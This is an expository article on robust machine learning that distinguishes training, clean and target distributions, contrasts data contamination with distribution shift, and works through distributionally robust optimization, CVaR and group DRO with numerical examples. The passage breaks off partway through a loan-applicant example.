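# Training and Target Distributions in Robust Learning: Choosing the Test Set for a Robust Model

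## Training, clean and target distributions

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or X-rays with a diagnosis. Training produces a model, which predicts the labels of new inputs. Developers usually judge a model on examples set aside before training. This works when the model's later inputs resemble its training examples. Often they do not, because a hospital buys a different scanner, spammers change their wording, or someone has tampered with the training data. Robust learning is the study of methods that keep a model's predictions good despite such differences. To support a claim of robustness, a developer has to test the model on some set of examples, and the same model can perform very well on one set and poorly on another.

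### Loss and empirical risk minimization

A distribution, written P, assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input x and a label y. A sample is a finite list of such pairs, usually drawn independently of one another. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores how bad the prediction of model f is when the true label is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. The expected loss of a model, also known as its risk, is the average loss over an endless stream of examples from P:

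$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The subscript matters. A model has no expected loss as such, only an expected loss under some distribution.

Nobody knows P exactly, so a learner has to work from a sample of n examples. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard method. From a class F of candidate models, it picks the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples:

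$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ERM as an approximation. The learner would like to minimize expected loss under the distribution that generated the data, but it can compute only the sample average, so it minimizes that instead. The approximation is good when the sample is large and the class of models is not too flexible. The formula involves no distribution other than the one that generated the data.

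A flexible enough model can memorize every training example and still guess at random on new ones, so low training loss alone is weak evidence that a model generalizes. Developers therefore divide their data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing among models and settings, and a test set for a final measurement. *Generalization*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, advises against using the test set until every choice is made.

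### What a random hold-out estimates

The usual way to make this division is to shuffle the data and hold out a random portion. The training distribution, P_train, is the distribution that the learner's examples come from, including any contamination. Each held-out example is a fresh draw from P_train that was not used to fit the model, so the average loss over these examples is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss on P_train. *Cross-validation* (2021) notes that the estimate applies to the model fitted on the remaining data. Refitting on the whole dataset produces a slightly different model.

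The estimate can be very precise. For an error rate, its standard deviation is at most √(0.25/m), where m is the number of held-out examples. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, about 2,500 examples reduce the standard deviation to one percentage point, and 10,000 reduce two standard deviations to one point. A guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at finite sample sizes, requires roughly 15,000. But these figures all describe how close the hold-out average is to the expected loss on P_train. A larger hold-out set narrows that difference but has no effect on the gap between P_train and any other distribution.

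Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example of how wide the gap can be. A company working on self-driving cars needed a roadside detector. Real labelled images were expensive, so it added synthetic ones from a game engine. The detector did very well on test data from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to find that texture. The hold-out correctly measured performance on rendered roads, but the company needed a detector that worked on real ones.

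### Three distributions

Two more distributions are needed to describe what went wrong in such cases. The clean distribution, P_clean, is the one the training data would have had without contamination. The target distribution, P_target, is the one on which the model is meant to perform. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, arrange the three in a chain, which in the present symbols runs:

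$$P_{\text{clean}} \xrightarrow{\ \text{contamination}\ } P_{\text{train}} \xrightarrow{\ \text{sampling}\ } \text{training sample} \xrightarrow{\ \text{shift}\ } P_{\text{target}}$$

The shift in the last step moves P_target away from P_clean. A model can therefore do badly on the target for three separate reasons: the training sample may have been too small to represent P_train, contamination may have made P_train differ from P_clean, or changed conditions may have made P_target differ from P_clean. In the standard textbook setting, all three distributions coincide, so a random hold-out estimates the model's performance on each of them. When the distributions differ, it estimates performance only on P_train.

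If a spam filter learns from users' reports and a spammer opens a thousand accounts to report junk mail as legitimate, P_train differs from P_clean. If the company then sells the filter in a country where people write different email, P_target also differs from P_clean, though either difference can occur without the other.

The company's customers care about the expected loss on P_target. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls this the target risk and defines it for a fixed model, regardless of how the developer obtained that model. Minimizing the risk on P_train does not generally minimize the target risk, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) makes explicit by writing the two risks side by side.

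P_target also has to be chosen, because a dataset doesn't show where its owner intends to use a model. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways. It would also have scored nearly perfectly on a random hold-out from the same collection. But the test was meant for older men, both ill and healthy, and the collection included very few healthy older men.

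### Kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs and labels factors as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). In each common kind of shift, one factor stays fixed and the other changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. The textbook's example is a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then has to label cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the training data contained few or no pictures like it.

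In label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, flu symptoms are much the same all year, but many more people have flu in winter. If 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of everyone else does, a coughing patient has about a 30% chance of having flu when 5% of patients have it, and about a 77% chance when 30% do. So label shift usually changes the probability of the label given the input too, but the change in prevalence fully explains this. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which deals with estimating how common each label is, rightly calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift subtle.

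A shift in Y given X, which many authors call concept shift, is a change in the relation between input and label. The same paper gives the example of sorting news into local and world stories. A report on a council election in Lyon is local news for a newspaper in Lyon and world news for one in Chicago, so the right labels can change even if the articles don't.

This last kind of shift is the hardest to test for, because the inputs may not change at all. Dive into Deep Learning describes the extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, nobody could detect the change. No learning method can be robust to every shift, and every robustness claim depends on some assumption about how P_target relates to the training data.

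The definitions compare the label probabilities for a given input under two distributions, so they require inputs that occur under both. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the two sets of possible inputs do not match. The cartoon example has this problem if the training data contain no cartoons. The data then do not determine label probabilities for cartoons, and the claim that those probabilities "stay the same" depends on what people know about cats.

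### Measuring the gap

Knowing the kind of shift leaves open its size. Two measures of the distance between distributions P and Q recur in work on robustness. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_{A}\,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

A thermometer shows only 0 °C or 10 °C. Under P it shows 0 °C on 80% of days and 10 °C on 20%, and under Q it shows each on half of the days. The probability of 0 °C differs by 0.3 between P and Q, and no event differs by more, so the total variation distance is 0.3.

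Wasserstein-1 distance takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth of total weight 1. The distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

$$W_1(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[c(z, z')]$$

Here c(z, z′) is the cost of moving a unit of weight from z to z′, and Π(P, Q) is the set of transport plans from P to Q. For the thermometer, the optimal plan moves a weight of 0.3 from 0 °C to 10 °C, so the distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3 degrees. If the higher reading were 100 °C, the Wasserstein distance would be 30 degrees, but the total variation distance would still be 0.3.

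Total variation and Wasserstein distance can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose an instrument always reads 20 °C. If a clerk mistypes 1% of the readings as 1,020 °C, the total variation distance from the original is only 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 10 degrees. If the instrument instead drifts so that it always reads 20.1 °C, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 degrees. Total variation therefore suits contamination, where a small share of examples may have changed by any amount. One way to express a contamination fraction of ε is TV(P_clean, P_train) ≤ ε. Wasserstein distance is natural when one distribution arises from the other through perturbations, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out. Either distance can set the size of an ambiguity set, the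 collection of distributions that a robust method guards against.

Both distances limit how much a change of distribution can increase a model's expected loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected losses under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between examples, the expected losses differ by at most L × W₁(P, Q). Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound of the same form for ERM, in which the possible harm on the target grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance, and construct an example in which the harm grows that fast. These are upper bounds, and two models can perform very differently under the same shift.

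### Two groups and a reversed ranking

Suppose 95% of the training examples are in group A and 5% are in group B, while the target distribution is split evenly between the groups. A developer has trained two models and wants to know which is better. Within each group, each model is as accurate on the target distribution as it was on the training data.

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Random hold-out (95% A, 5% B) | Target (50% A, 50% B) |
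|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98% | 50% | 95.6% | 74% |
| Model 2 | 94% | 90% | 93.8% | 92% |

The hold-out figure for model 1 is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 50 = 95.6, and the same calculation gives the other figures. Model 1 leads by 1.8 points on the hold-out but trails by 18 on the target.

This is because errors on a small group have little effect on an average. Beery (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a 20% minority, where getting half of the minority wrong adds only 10 points to the average error. Here the minority is 5%, so the same failure adds 2.5 points. ERM minimizes the same kind of average, so it would also favour model 1 if accuracy on the training examples followed this pattern.

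Model 1 is better on P_train, so more held-out data from P_train would make matters worse by making the developer very sure that model 1 is the better model. With 10,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation of each model's score is about a quarter of a point or less, so a lead of 1.8 points looks decisive.

If group B makes up a share b of the target, model 1 scores 98 − 48b and model 2 scores 94 − 4b, so model 2 is better once b exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A rise in group B from 5% to 10% of cases is therefore enough to change the ranking. If B rises from 5% to 50% and only the group shares change, the total variation distance between P_train and P_target is 0.45. This shift adds 21.6 points to the error of model 1 and 1.8 points to the error of model 2.

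For this reason, a claim about performance on P_target needs a target-matched test set, meaning labelled examples from P_target or examples reweighted to represent it. Reweighting would be enough in this example. A hold-out of 10,000 contains about 500 examples of B, and a developer who knows each example's group and the even split of the target can weight each B example by 10 and each A example by about 0.5. The weighted average then estimates the right quantities, 74% and 92%, although half the weight in each estimate comes from those 500 examples. This method assumes that only the group shares differ. If the right labels within B had also changed, or if someone had corrupted the labels in the hold-out, the weighted average would be wrong, and the developer could not detect the error from the hold-out alone.

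## Telling contaminated training data from a changed target

Reweighting a hold-out set can correct for a change in group shares but not for corrupted labels, so a developer has to know which has happened before choosing a test set. The developer needs to know this even earlier, when choosing what training should minimize. A method that protects against a changed target can worsen the damage from contaminated data, and a method that removes contamination can delete the examples that matter most on a changed target.

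### Before and after the decision

Blanchet and colleagues, in their review of robust methods, sort overfitting, shift and contamination by whether they arise before or after the decision, which in machine learning is the choice of a model. Overfitting to a small sample and shift come after it, because both appear when the fitted model is applied to examples from outside its sample. Contamination comes before it. In a pure case of shift, only P_target differs from P_clean, while in a pure case of contamination, only P_train does.

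More data of the same kind helps only with overfitting. According to Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, the error from random sampling is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the sample size, whereas the effect of adversarial corruption typically does not shrink as n grows.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) describes causes of contamination ranging from mistakes by the people who compile a dataset to deliberate poisoning. Distribution shift, too, can come from ordinary change or from an attacker. When there is an attacker, the timing of the attack affects what the attacker knows. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who acts after training, has full access to the finished model and designs inputs to make it fail.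 An attacker who corrupts the data before training does not know which model the learner will choose.

### The order of moves

Blanchet and colleagues express this difference as two games between a learner and an imagined opponent. In the shift game, the learner sees a clean sample and picks a model. The opponent then looks at the model and picks the target distribution from an ambiguity set. The learner has no chance to respond, so a cautious learner picks the model whose worst case is least bad. This is the objective of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), also known as min-max:

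$$\min_{f \in F}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(\hat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here P̂ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n, and U(P̂) is an ambiguity set around it.

In the contamination game, the opponent moves first and corrupts the data, and the target stays at P_clean. The learner then sees the corrupted sample and can try to undo the damage. To do so, the learner draws up a rectification set R(P̂), which contains the distributions that the data might have had before the contamination. The learner then picks a model and a distribution together so that the loss is as low as possible. This objective is min-min:

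$$\min_{f \in F}\ \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}(\hat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The inner minimum in effect assumes that the examples that fit badly are the corrupted ones. This assumption is optimistic, but statisticians have long made it. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that the optimistic objective reproduces the median and many other estimators from robust statistics, the field that studies estimation from contaminated samples.

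### Ten observations

Suppose a learner has ten observations, nine equal to 0 and one equal to 10. The learner has to predict future values with a single number θ, and the loss is squared error.

ERM minimizes the average loss, (9θ² + (10 − θ)²)/10. The minimum is at the mean, so ERM answers 1.

A pessimistic learner might minimize the average of the two worst losses. This is a min-max objective in which the opponent can reweight the observations but can give each at most half of the total weight. For θ between 0 and 5, the two worst losses are (10 − θ)², from the observation at 10, and θ², from one of the zeros. Their average falls until θ reaches 5. Above 5, the two worst losses both come from zeros and their average rises, so the pessimistic answer is 5.

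An optimistic learner might drop the worst-fitting point and minimize the average loss on the other nine. This is a min-min objective whose rectification set contains every sample obtained by removing one observation. Here the learner drops the 10 and predicts 0, which brings the loss to zero.

The pessimistic opponent had more freedom here than the optimistic learner, but that is not the main reason the answers differ. If the opponent could only remove one observation, it would remove a zero, and the pessimistic answer would be 10/9 (about 1.1). That is still above ERM's answer, while the optimistic answer, 0, is below it.

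The best answer depends on where the 10 came from. Someone may have planted it, in which case the target is all zeros. Or it may be genuine, an early case of something that will make up half of the target.

| Method | Answer | Target loss if all zeros | Target loss if half at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Average of the two worst losses | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Dropping the worst-fitting point | 0 | 0 | 50 |

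The ranking of the three methods reverses between the two targets, with ERM in the middle both times. More generally, if a share q of the target lies at 10, the expected losses are 1 + 80q for ERM, 25 for the pessimistic answer and 100q for the optimistic one. The optimistic answer, which drops the point, is best when q is below 5%, ERM is best between 5% and 30%, and the pessimistic answer is best above 30%.

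Kamath notes that an adversary who alters a single observation can move the mean by any amount. If the planted value were 1,000 instead of 10, ERM would give 100 and the pessimistic method 500, while dropping the worst-fitting point would still give 0. Li and colleagues observe that a DRO method based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst losses, puts all its weight on the observations with the largest losses. In this sense, they call the method the opposite of robust estimation from contaminated data.

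If the ambiguity set is large enough to contain P_clean, the min-max objective limits the loss on P_clean, whatever the contamination was, but that limit can be far above the lowest achievable loss. In the example, the set already contains P_clean, because the opponent can put all the weight on zeros. The objective guarantees a loss of at most 25 on the clean distribution, and the actual loss is exactly 25, although a loss of 0 was achievable.

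### An objection to optimism

Optimism provides no protection if its assumption is wrong. Chan and colleagues describe the min-min objective as "antithetical to a robust formulation". They complain that its supporters defend it by its resemblance to well-known robust estimators instead of deriving its protection from first principles.

Chan and colleagues trace the conflict between the two objectives to a missing assumption about P_clean. If P_clean could be any distribution, the ambiguity set has to include distributions that put some weight on an arbitrarily extreme value, and the min-max objective heavily emphasizes such values. If the learner knows that P_clean belongs to a narrow family, such as the normal distributions, most of those distributions are excluded. They argue that the min-max objective then no longer tends to emphasize large losses, so it can also be used against contamination.

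Blanchet and colleagues can answer part of the complaint. They show that for estimating a mean when contamination is bounded in total variation distance, a min-min estimator achieves the best possible dependence on the contamination fraction, the dimension and the sample size. However, they assume that the clean distribution has thin tails, and they restrict the rectification set to suitably well-behaved distributions. So the case for optimism also relies on knowing something about P_clean, and the dispute is partly about how openly a method's assumptions should be stated.

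### Why the sample cannot settle it

Suppose P_clean is all zeros and a saboteur replaces a tenth of the data with 10s. P_train is then the same as if nobody had interfered and P_clean produced a 10 one time in ten, so no calculation on the sample can distinguish the two cases, however large the sample is. University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025), an introduction to robust statistics, gives the general rule that without some structure in the uncorrupted data, nobody can tell whether the data at hand are original or corrupted.

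A random hold-out does not help either. On a large hold-out with a tenth of its values at 10, ERM's answer would have a loss of 9, the pessimistic answer 25 and the optimistic answer 10. ERM would score best whether the training data were contaminated or the target had changed, though it is not the best method for either target in the table.

Automatic tuning can make the choice, but somebody still has to supply validation data from the right distribution. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) built a training procedure in which optimism and pessimism are settings, along with the strength of several robust methods, and a search picks the combination that does best on validation data. In one experiment, they trained a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, on comparisons of helpfulness and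 tested it on comparisons of harmlessness. The combination that did best on held-out helpfulness data was wrong on 47.4% of the harmlessness comparisons. When they used some harmlessness data for the selection, the error fell to 32.1%.

Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge from outside the sample. If the observations are readings of a constant, and the instrument's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a genuine 10 among zeros would almost never occur, so dropping it is reasonable. If they are insurance claims, it is ordinary for nine customers to have no claim in a year and one to have a large claim.

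Real datasets pose the same problem on a larger scale, because a model tends to have high loss both on mislabelled examples and on correctly labelled examples of a rare kind. Many DRO methods give more weight to high-loss examples. This helps a neglected minority, as Blanchet and colleagues explain, but it also increases the influence of wrong labels. Trimming the worst-fitting examples reduces the influence of wrong labels but further neglects the minority.

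Waterbirds, a standard test of robustness, contains both kinds of example. Its photographs usually show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and some images are mislabelled, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tested an automatic signal for finding the birds on unusual backgrounds. The signal found 70.4% of them and was about ten times as likely to flag them as other images. But only 169 of the 462 images it flagged showed birds on unusual backgrounds, so any single flag was more likely to be wrong than right.

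Detectors of label errors can make the opposite mistake. In the experiments of *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), filtering out the least trusted examples removed minority-class examples at a higher rate than examples overall. Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, made the removals more balanced. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) raises a related worry about rare signs that differ only in handshape, movement or location. A model cannot distinguish a mislabelled sample from a correctly labelled hard one, so noise-resistant training may blur the distinctions between these signs with little effect on average accuracy. The paper does not test this.

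### Evidence about how the data arose

A developer therefore has to investigate the data's history, and a natural place to start is provenance, the record of where each example came from and who handled it. Bad data is much easier to plant among labels from anonymous users than among readings from a locked instrument. But provenance mostly shows what could have gone wrong, and the developer needs other evidence to determine whether it did.

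Collection logs can show whether the odd examples share a device, an annotator, an account or a date. If every 10 came from one sensor in the week before it failed, a fault probably produced them. If the 10s are spread over many sensors and months, they are more likely to be genuine. A cluster doesn't prove there was a fault, since the same hospital can have both a faulty scanner and unusual patients.

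A more direct method is to have experts re-label a random sample of the training examples without seeing the existing labels. If they find 20 errors in 200 examples, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The sample should be random because checking only the flagged examples gives no estimate of how many errors the flags missed. Small groups need extra checks because a random sample of 200 may include only two or three examples from each. Re-labelling also can't detect contamination that adds no wrong labels. For example, if someone adds thousands of correctly labelled copies of one kind of email, P_train moves away from P_clean.

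Fresh data from a trusted source provide a further check. If a tenth of clean observations really were 10s, thirty new ones would all be zeros only about 4% of the time, so thirty zeros would be fairly strong evidence that the old 10 was an error or a plant, provided conditions have stayed the same. If they have changed, the difference between old and new data could instead be due to shift. Measuring the old cases again can separate the two explanations, at least for things that do not change over time. If an object that once measured 10 now measures 0, the original reading was probably wrong. If it still measures 10, the remaining question is how common such objects will be in the target.

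The right test set depends on the diagnosis. If overfitting is the only problem, a random hold-out is enough. If the data are contaminated but the target is unchanged, the test set has to represent P_clean, so it should contain examples from the original population with checked inputs and labels. An unchecked hold-out would contain its share of planted 10s, and the correct answer, 0, would score worse on it than ERM's answer, 1.

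If the data are clean but the target has changed, the developer needs labelled examples from the target, or a reweighted hold-out if only the frequencies have changed. Removing outliers from this test set would be a serious mistake, because without the 10s the answer 0 would get a perfect score, even though its loss on the half-and-half target is 50. If the training data are contaminated and the target has changed too, the test examples must come from the target and pass the checks on inputs and labels.

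If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can build a test set for each plausible target and report the results separately. Averaging the results would require judging how likely each explanation is, and the training sample provides no basis for that.

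## Choosing a distributionally robust objective

DRO is designed for cases where the evidence shows that the training data are clean but the target will differ from them in ways the developer cannot fully predict. As in the shift game, it picks the model whose worst expected loss over an ambiguity set U is lowest.

The set U contains the target distributions the developer considers possible. If U contains P_target, the model's expected loss on the target is at most this worst-case loss. Otherwise, the expected loss may be higher.

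A set that contains only the empirical distribution P̂ turns DRO back into ERM. A set that contains every distribution reduces the objective to the loss on the worst conceivable example, and few models do well on that. Most useful sets lie between these extremes and are balls, which contain every distribution within some radius of P̂. Which targets a ball contains depends heavily on how the developer measures distance.

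### Divergence balls

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio r = Q/P, which is how many times more common an example is under Q than under P:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[f(r)]$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is infinite if Q gives weight to examples that are impossible under P, so a divergence ball contains only reweighted versions of the existing data.

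In the two-group example, where group B rises from 5% of the training data to 50% of the target, the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.83. A ball of radius 0.5 would let B's share rise to about 38%, so it would not contain this target.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the easiest case to work through. The α-CVaR of a model is the mean of its worst α share of losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write it as a maximum over example weights, with a cap on each weight:

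$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Suppose five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and α is 0.4. The cap on each example's weight is 1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5, so the opponent puts half of the weight on each of the two largest losses. The CVaR is 1.2, while the ordinary average is 0.6. The pessimistic learner in the earlier ten-observation example minimized CVaR with α = 0.2.

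A learner does not have to search over weights, because the same number comes from a minimum over a single threshold η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ \ell_i - \eta)\Big\}$$

With η = 0.9, the five losses give 0.9 + 0.6/2 = 1.2, as before. Training can adjust η and the model together, and only examples with losses above η affect the model. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive a similar formula for a whole family of divergences, with CVaR as a limiting case. Blanchet and colleagues describe a simpler approximation for many divergence balls with a small radius, in which the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. If two models have the same average loss, the one whose losses vary less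 then has the lower worst-case loss under DRO.

The CVaR set around P_train contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution, even if nobody can say what its members have in common. With α = 0.1, it contains the even split between A and B, because that split makes no example more than 10 times as common as it is in training. It also contains some shifts in Y given X, since the opponent can favour one label over another for the same input. If the training data are all photographs, the set contains no cartoons, however small α is.

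In Duchi and Namkoong's experiments, DRO lowered losses on difficult subpopulations, but average performance was somewhat worse. They also point out that DRO is not guaranteed to outperform ERM on shifts other than the worst case.

### When DRO gives the same ranking as ERM

Developers usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is its average 0-1 loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that with this loss, a divergence ball is almost useless for choosing between models. Zhai and colleagues give a short proof of this for CVaR.

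Suppose a classifier gets a share e of the n examples wrong. Its loss is 1 on those en examples and 0 on the rest. The opponent can give each wrong example a weight of at most 1/(αn), so together they can carry a weight of en × 1/(αn) = e/α. Since the total weight is 1, the worst-case error is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

Ranking models by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error e, except that models with errors of at least α tie. Hu and colleagues show that other f-divergence balls preserve the ranking in the same way.

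In the earlier example, model 1 was 98% accurate on A and 50% on B, and model 2 was 94% accurate on A and 90% on B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on P_train | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Error on the worst 10% of examples | 44% | 62% |
| Error on the worst group | 50% | 10% |
| Error on the even target | 26% | 8% |

The even target is in the CVaR set for α = 0.1, so the upper limits of 44% for model 1 and 62% for model 2 both hold on it. CVaR ranks model 1 first, even though model 1's error on that target is more than three times model 2's. The 62% comes from an imaginary population made up mostly of the cases that model 2 gets wrong, nearly all of which are in group A, and no ordinary change in the world would collect exactly those cases.

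In practice, classifiers train on a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as cross-entropy, so DRO and ERM can still produce different models. Hu and colleagues found that this difference does not help much. With unlimited data and an unrestricted class of models, DRO with common substitutes has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P_train. With limited data and models, they show for binary classification that DRO converges to points where ERM could also converge with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. A steeper loss can be useful in regression, where models are often trained and tested on the same loss, but they argue that it mainly makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers.

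They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5. Eight comparisons involved shifts in class frequencies, and four involved shifts in subcategory frequencies within classes. Plain DRO had a higher average error than ERM in all twelve, although the difference was sometimes tiny. On the worst reweighting of the classes or subcategories, it beat ERM in only two.

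*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result for 0-1 loss to many other ways of summarizing losses, including quantiles and tilted risk, an exponentially weighted average. For each of them, a model with the lowest error rate is also optimal.

Zhai and colleagues avoided the result, without further assumptions about the target, by choosing a model at random for each prediction. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and no two misclassify the same example. Each classifier alone has a worst-10% error of 100%. A random choice among the five has an expected error of at most 20% on any example, so its worst-10% error is 20%. The average accuracy is still 90%, but the errors are spread over five times as many examples. This can be an improvement if no group should bear most of the errors, though some users may dislike getting different answers to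 the same question.

### Group DRO

The proof depends on the opponent being able to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues instead sorted the examples into groups and required every example in a group to have the same weight. The opponent then can't increase the weight of model 2's errors in group A without also increasing the weight of model 2's correct answers in that group.

In the experiments, this version had the lowest error on the worst reweighting of the groups in eleven of twelve comparisons and nearly tied with ERM in the twelfth. On a census dataset, it reduced that error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

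Hu and colleagues limited how far the group weights could move. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, allow any weights at all. If P_g is the distribution of examples in group g, their ambiguity set contains every mixture of the m groups:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g\ :\ q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1\Big\}$$

The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, and group DRO minimizes that group's loss. In the table above, it chooses model 2.

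*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example that groups patients by the combination of tests they had. The size of each group depends on which tests doctors ordered when the data were collected, and medical practice may change.

The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues updates the group weights and the model in turn. It starts with a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

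1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's current loss on the example and η_q is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups, A and B, have equal weights, the losses are 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B, and η_q is 0.5. After one draw from each group, ignoring any change in the model between draws, A's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.40 and B's rises to about 0.60. The model then takes larger steps on B. As the loss on B falls, B's weight grows more slowly.

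An earlier algorithm updated the weights by picking the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that their own algorithm approaches the best achievable worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their training losses are not convex.

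A simpler option is to fix the group weights in advance. Giving every group the same total weight, for example, trains the model for a target in which all groups have equal shares. The losses may still differ across groups, because some groups are harder to learn than others. When losses are convex, the DRO solution minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weighting produces a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

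Group DRO also has little effect if a network fits every training example perfectly, because the training loss is then zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO did better than ERM on new data only when they prevented this perfect fit with regularization or early stopping.

The group set can contain very large shifts, including a target made up entirely of a group that was 5% of the training data. But it excludes changes within a group. If group B consists of patients from two hospitals and the model fails at the smaller one, B's average loss can hide the failure, and no mixture of A and B will reveal it. The set also excludes any group with no training examples.

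The choice of groups therefore determines which shifts the method protects against. With one group per label, the set covers label shift. With one group for each combination of label and background, as in the Waterbirds data, it also covers targets in which waterbirds appear mostly over land. Hu and colleagues also suggest grouping examples by when and where they were collected, since examples from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together.

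Developers of language models now use group DRO with topics or data sources as the groups. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists uses in pretraining, preference training and distillation, in which one model learns from another. One listed method, DoReMi, trains a small model with group DRO to decide how much of each kind of text to use in pretraining.

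### Shifts restricted to inputs

If nobody can name the groups, a developer can instead assume covariate shift, where the opponent chooses weights that depend on the input but not on the label. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) develops this approach for every subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a share α of the data. Its objective is the CVaR, across inputs, of the loss averaged over the labels each input might have. An ordinary CVaR uses the loss on each example, which also depends on which label happened to be drawn.

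Suppose 90% of loan applicants are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type. In the common group 60% repay, and in the rare group 10% do. Rule 1 predicts that everybody repays, and rule 2 predicts that nobody does.

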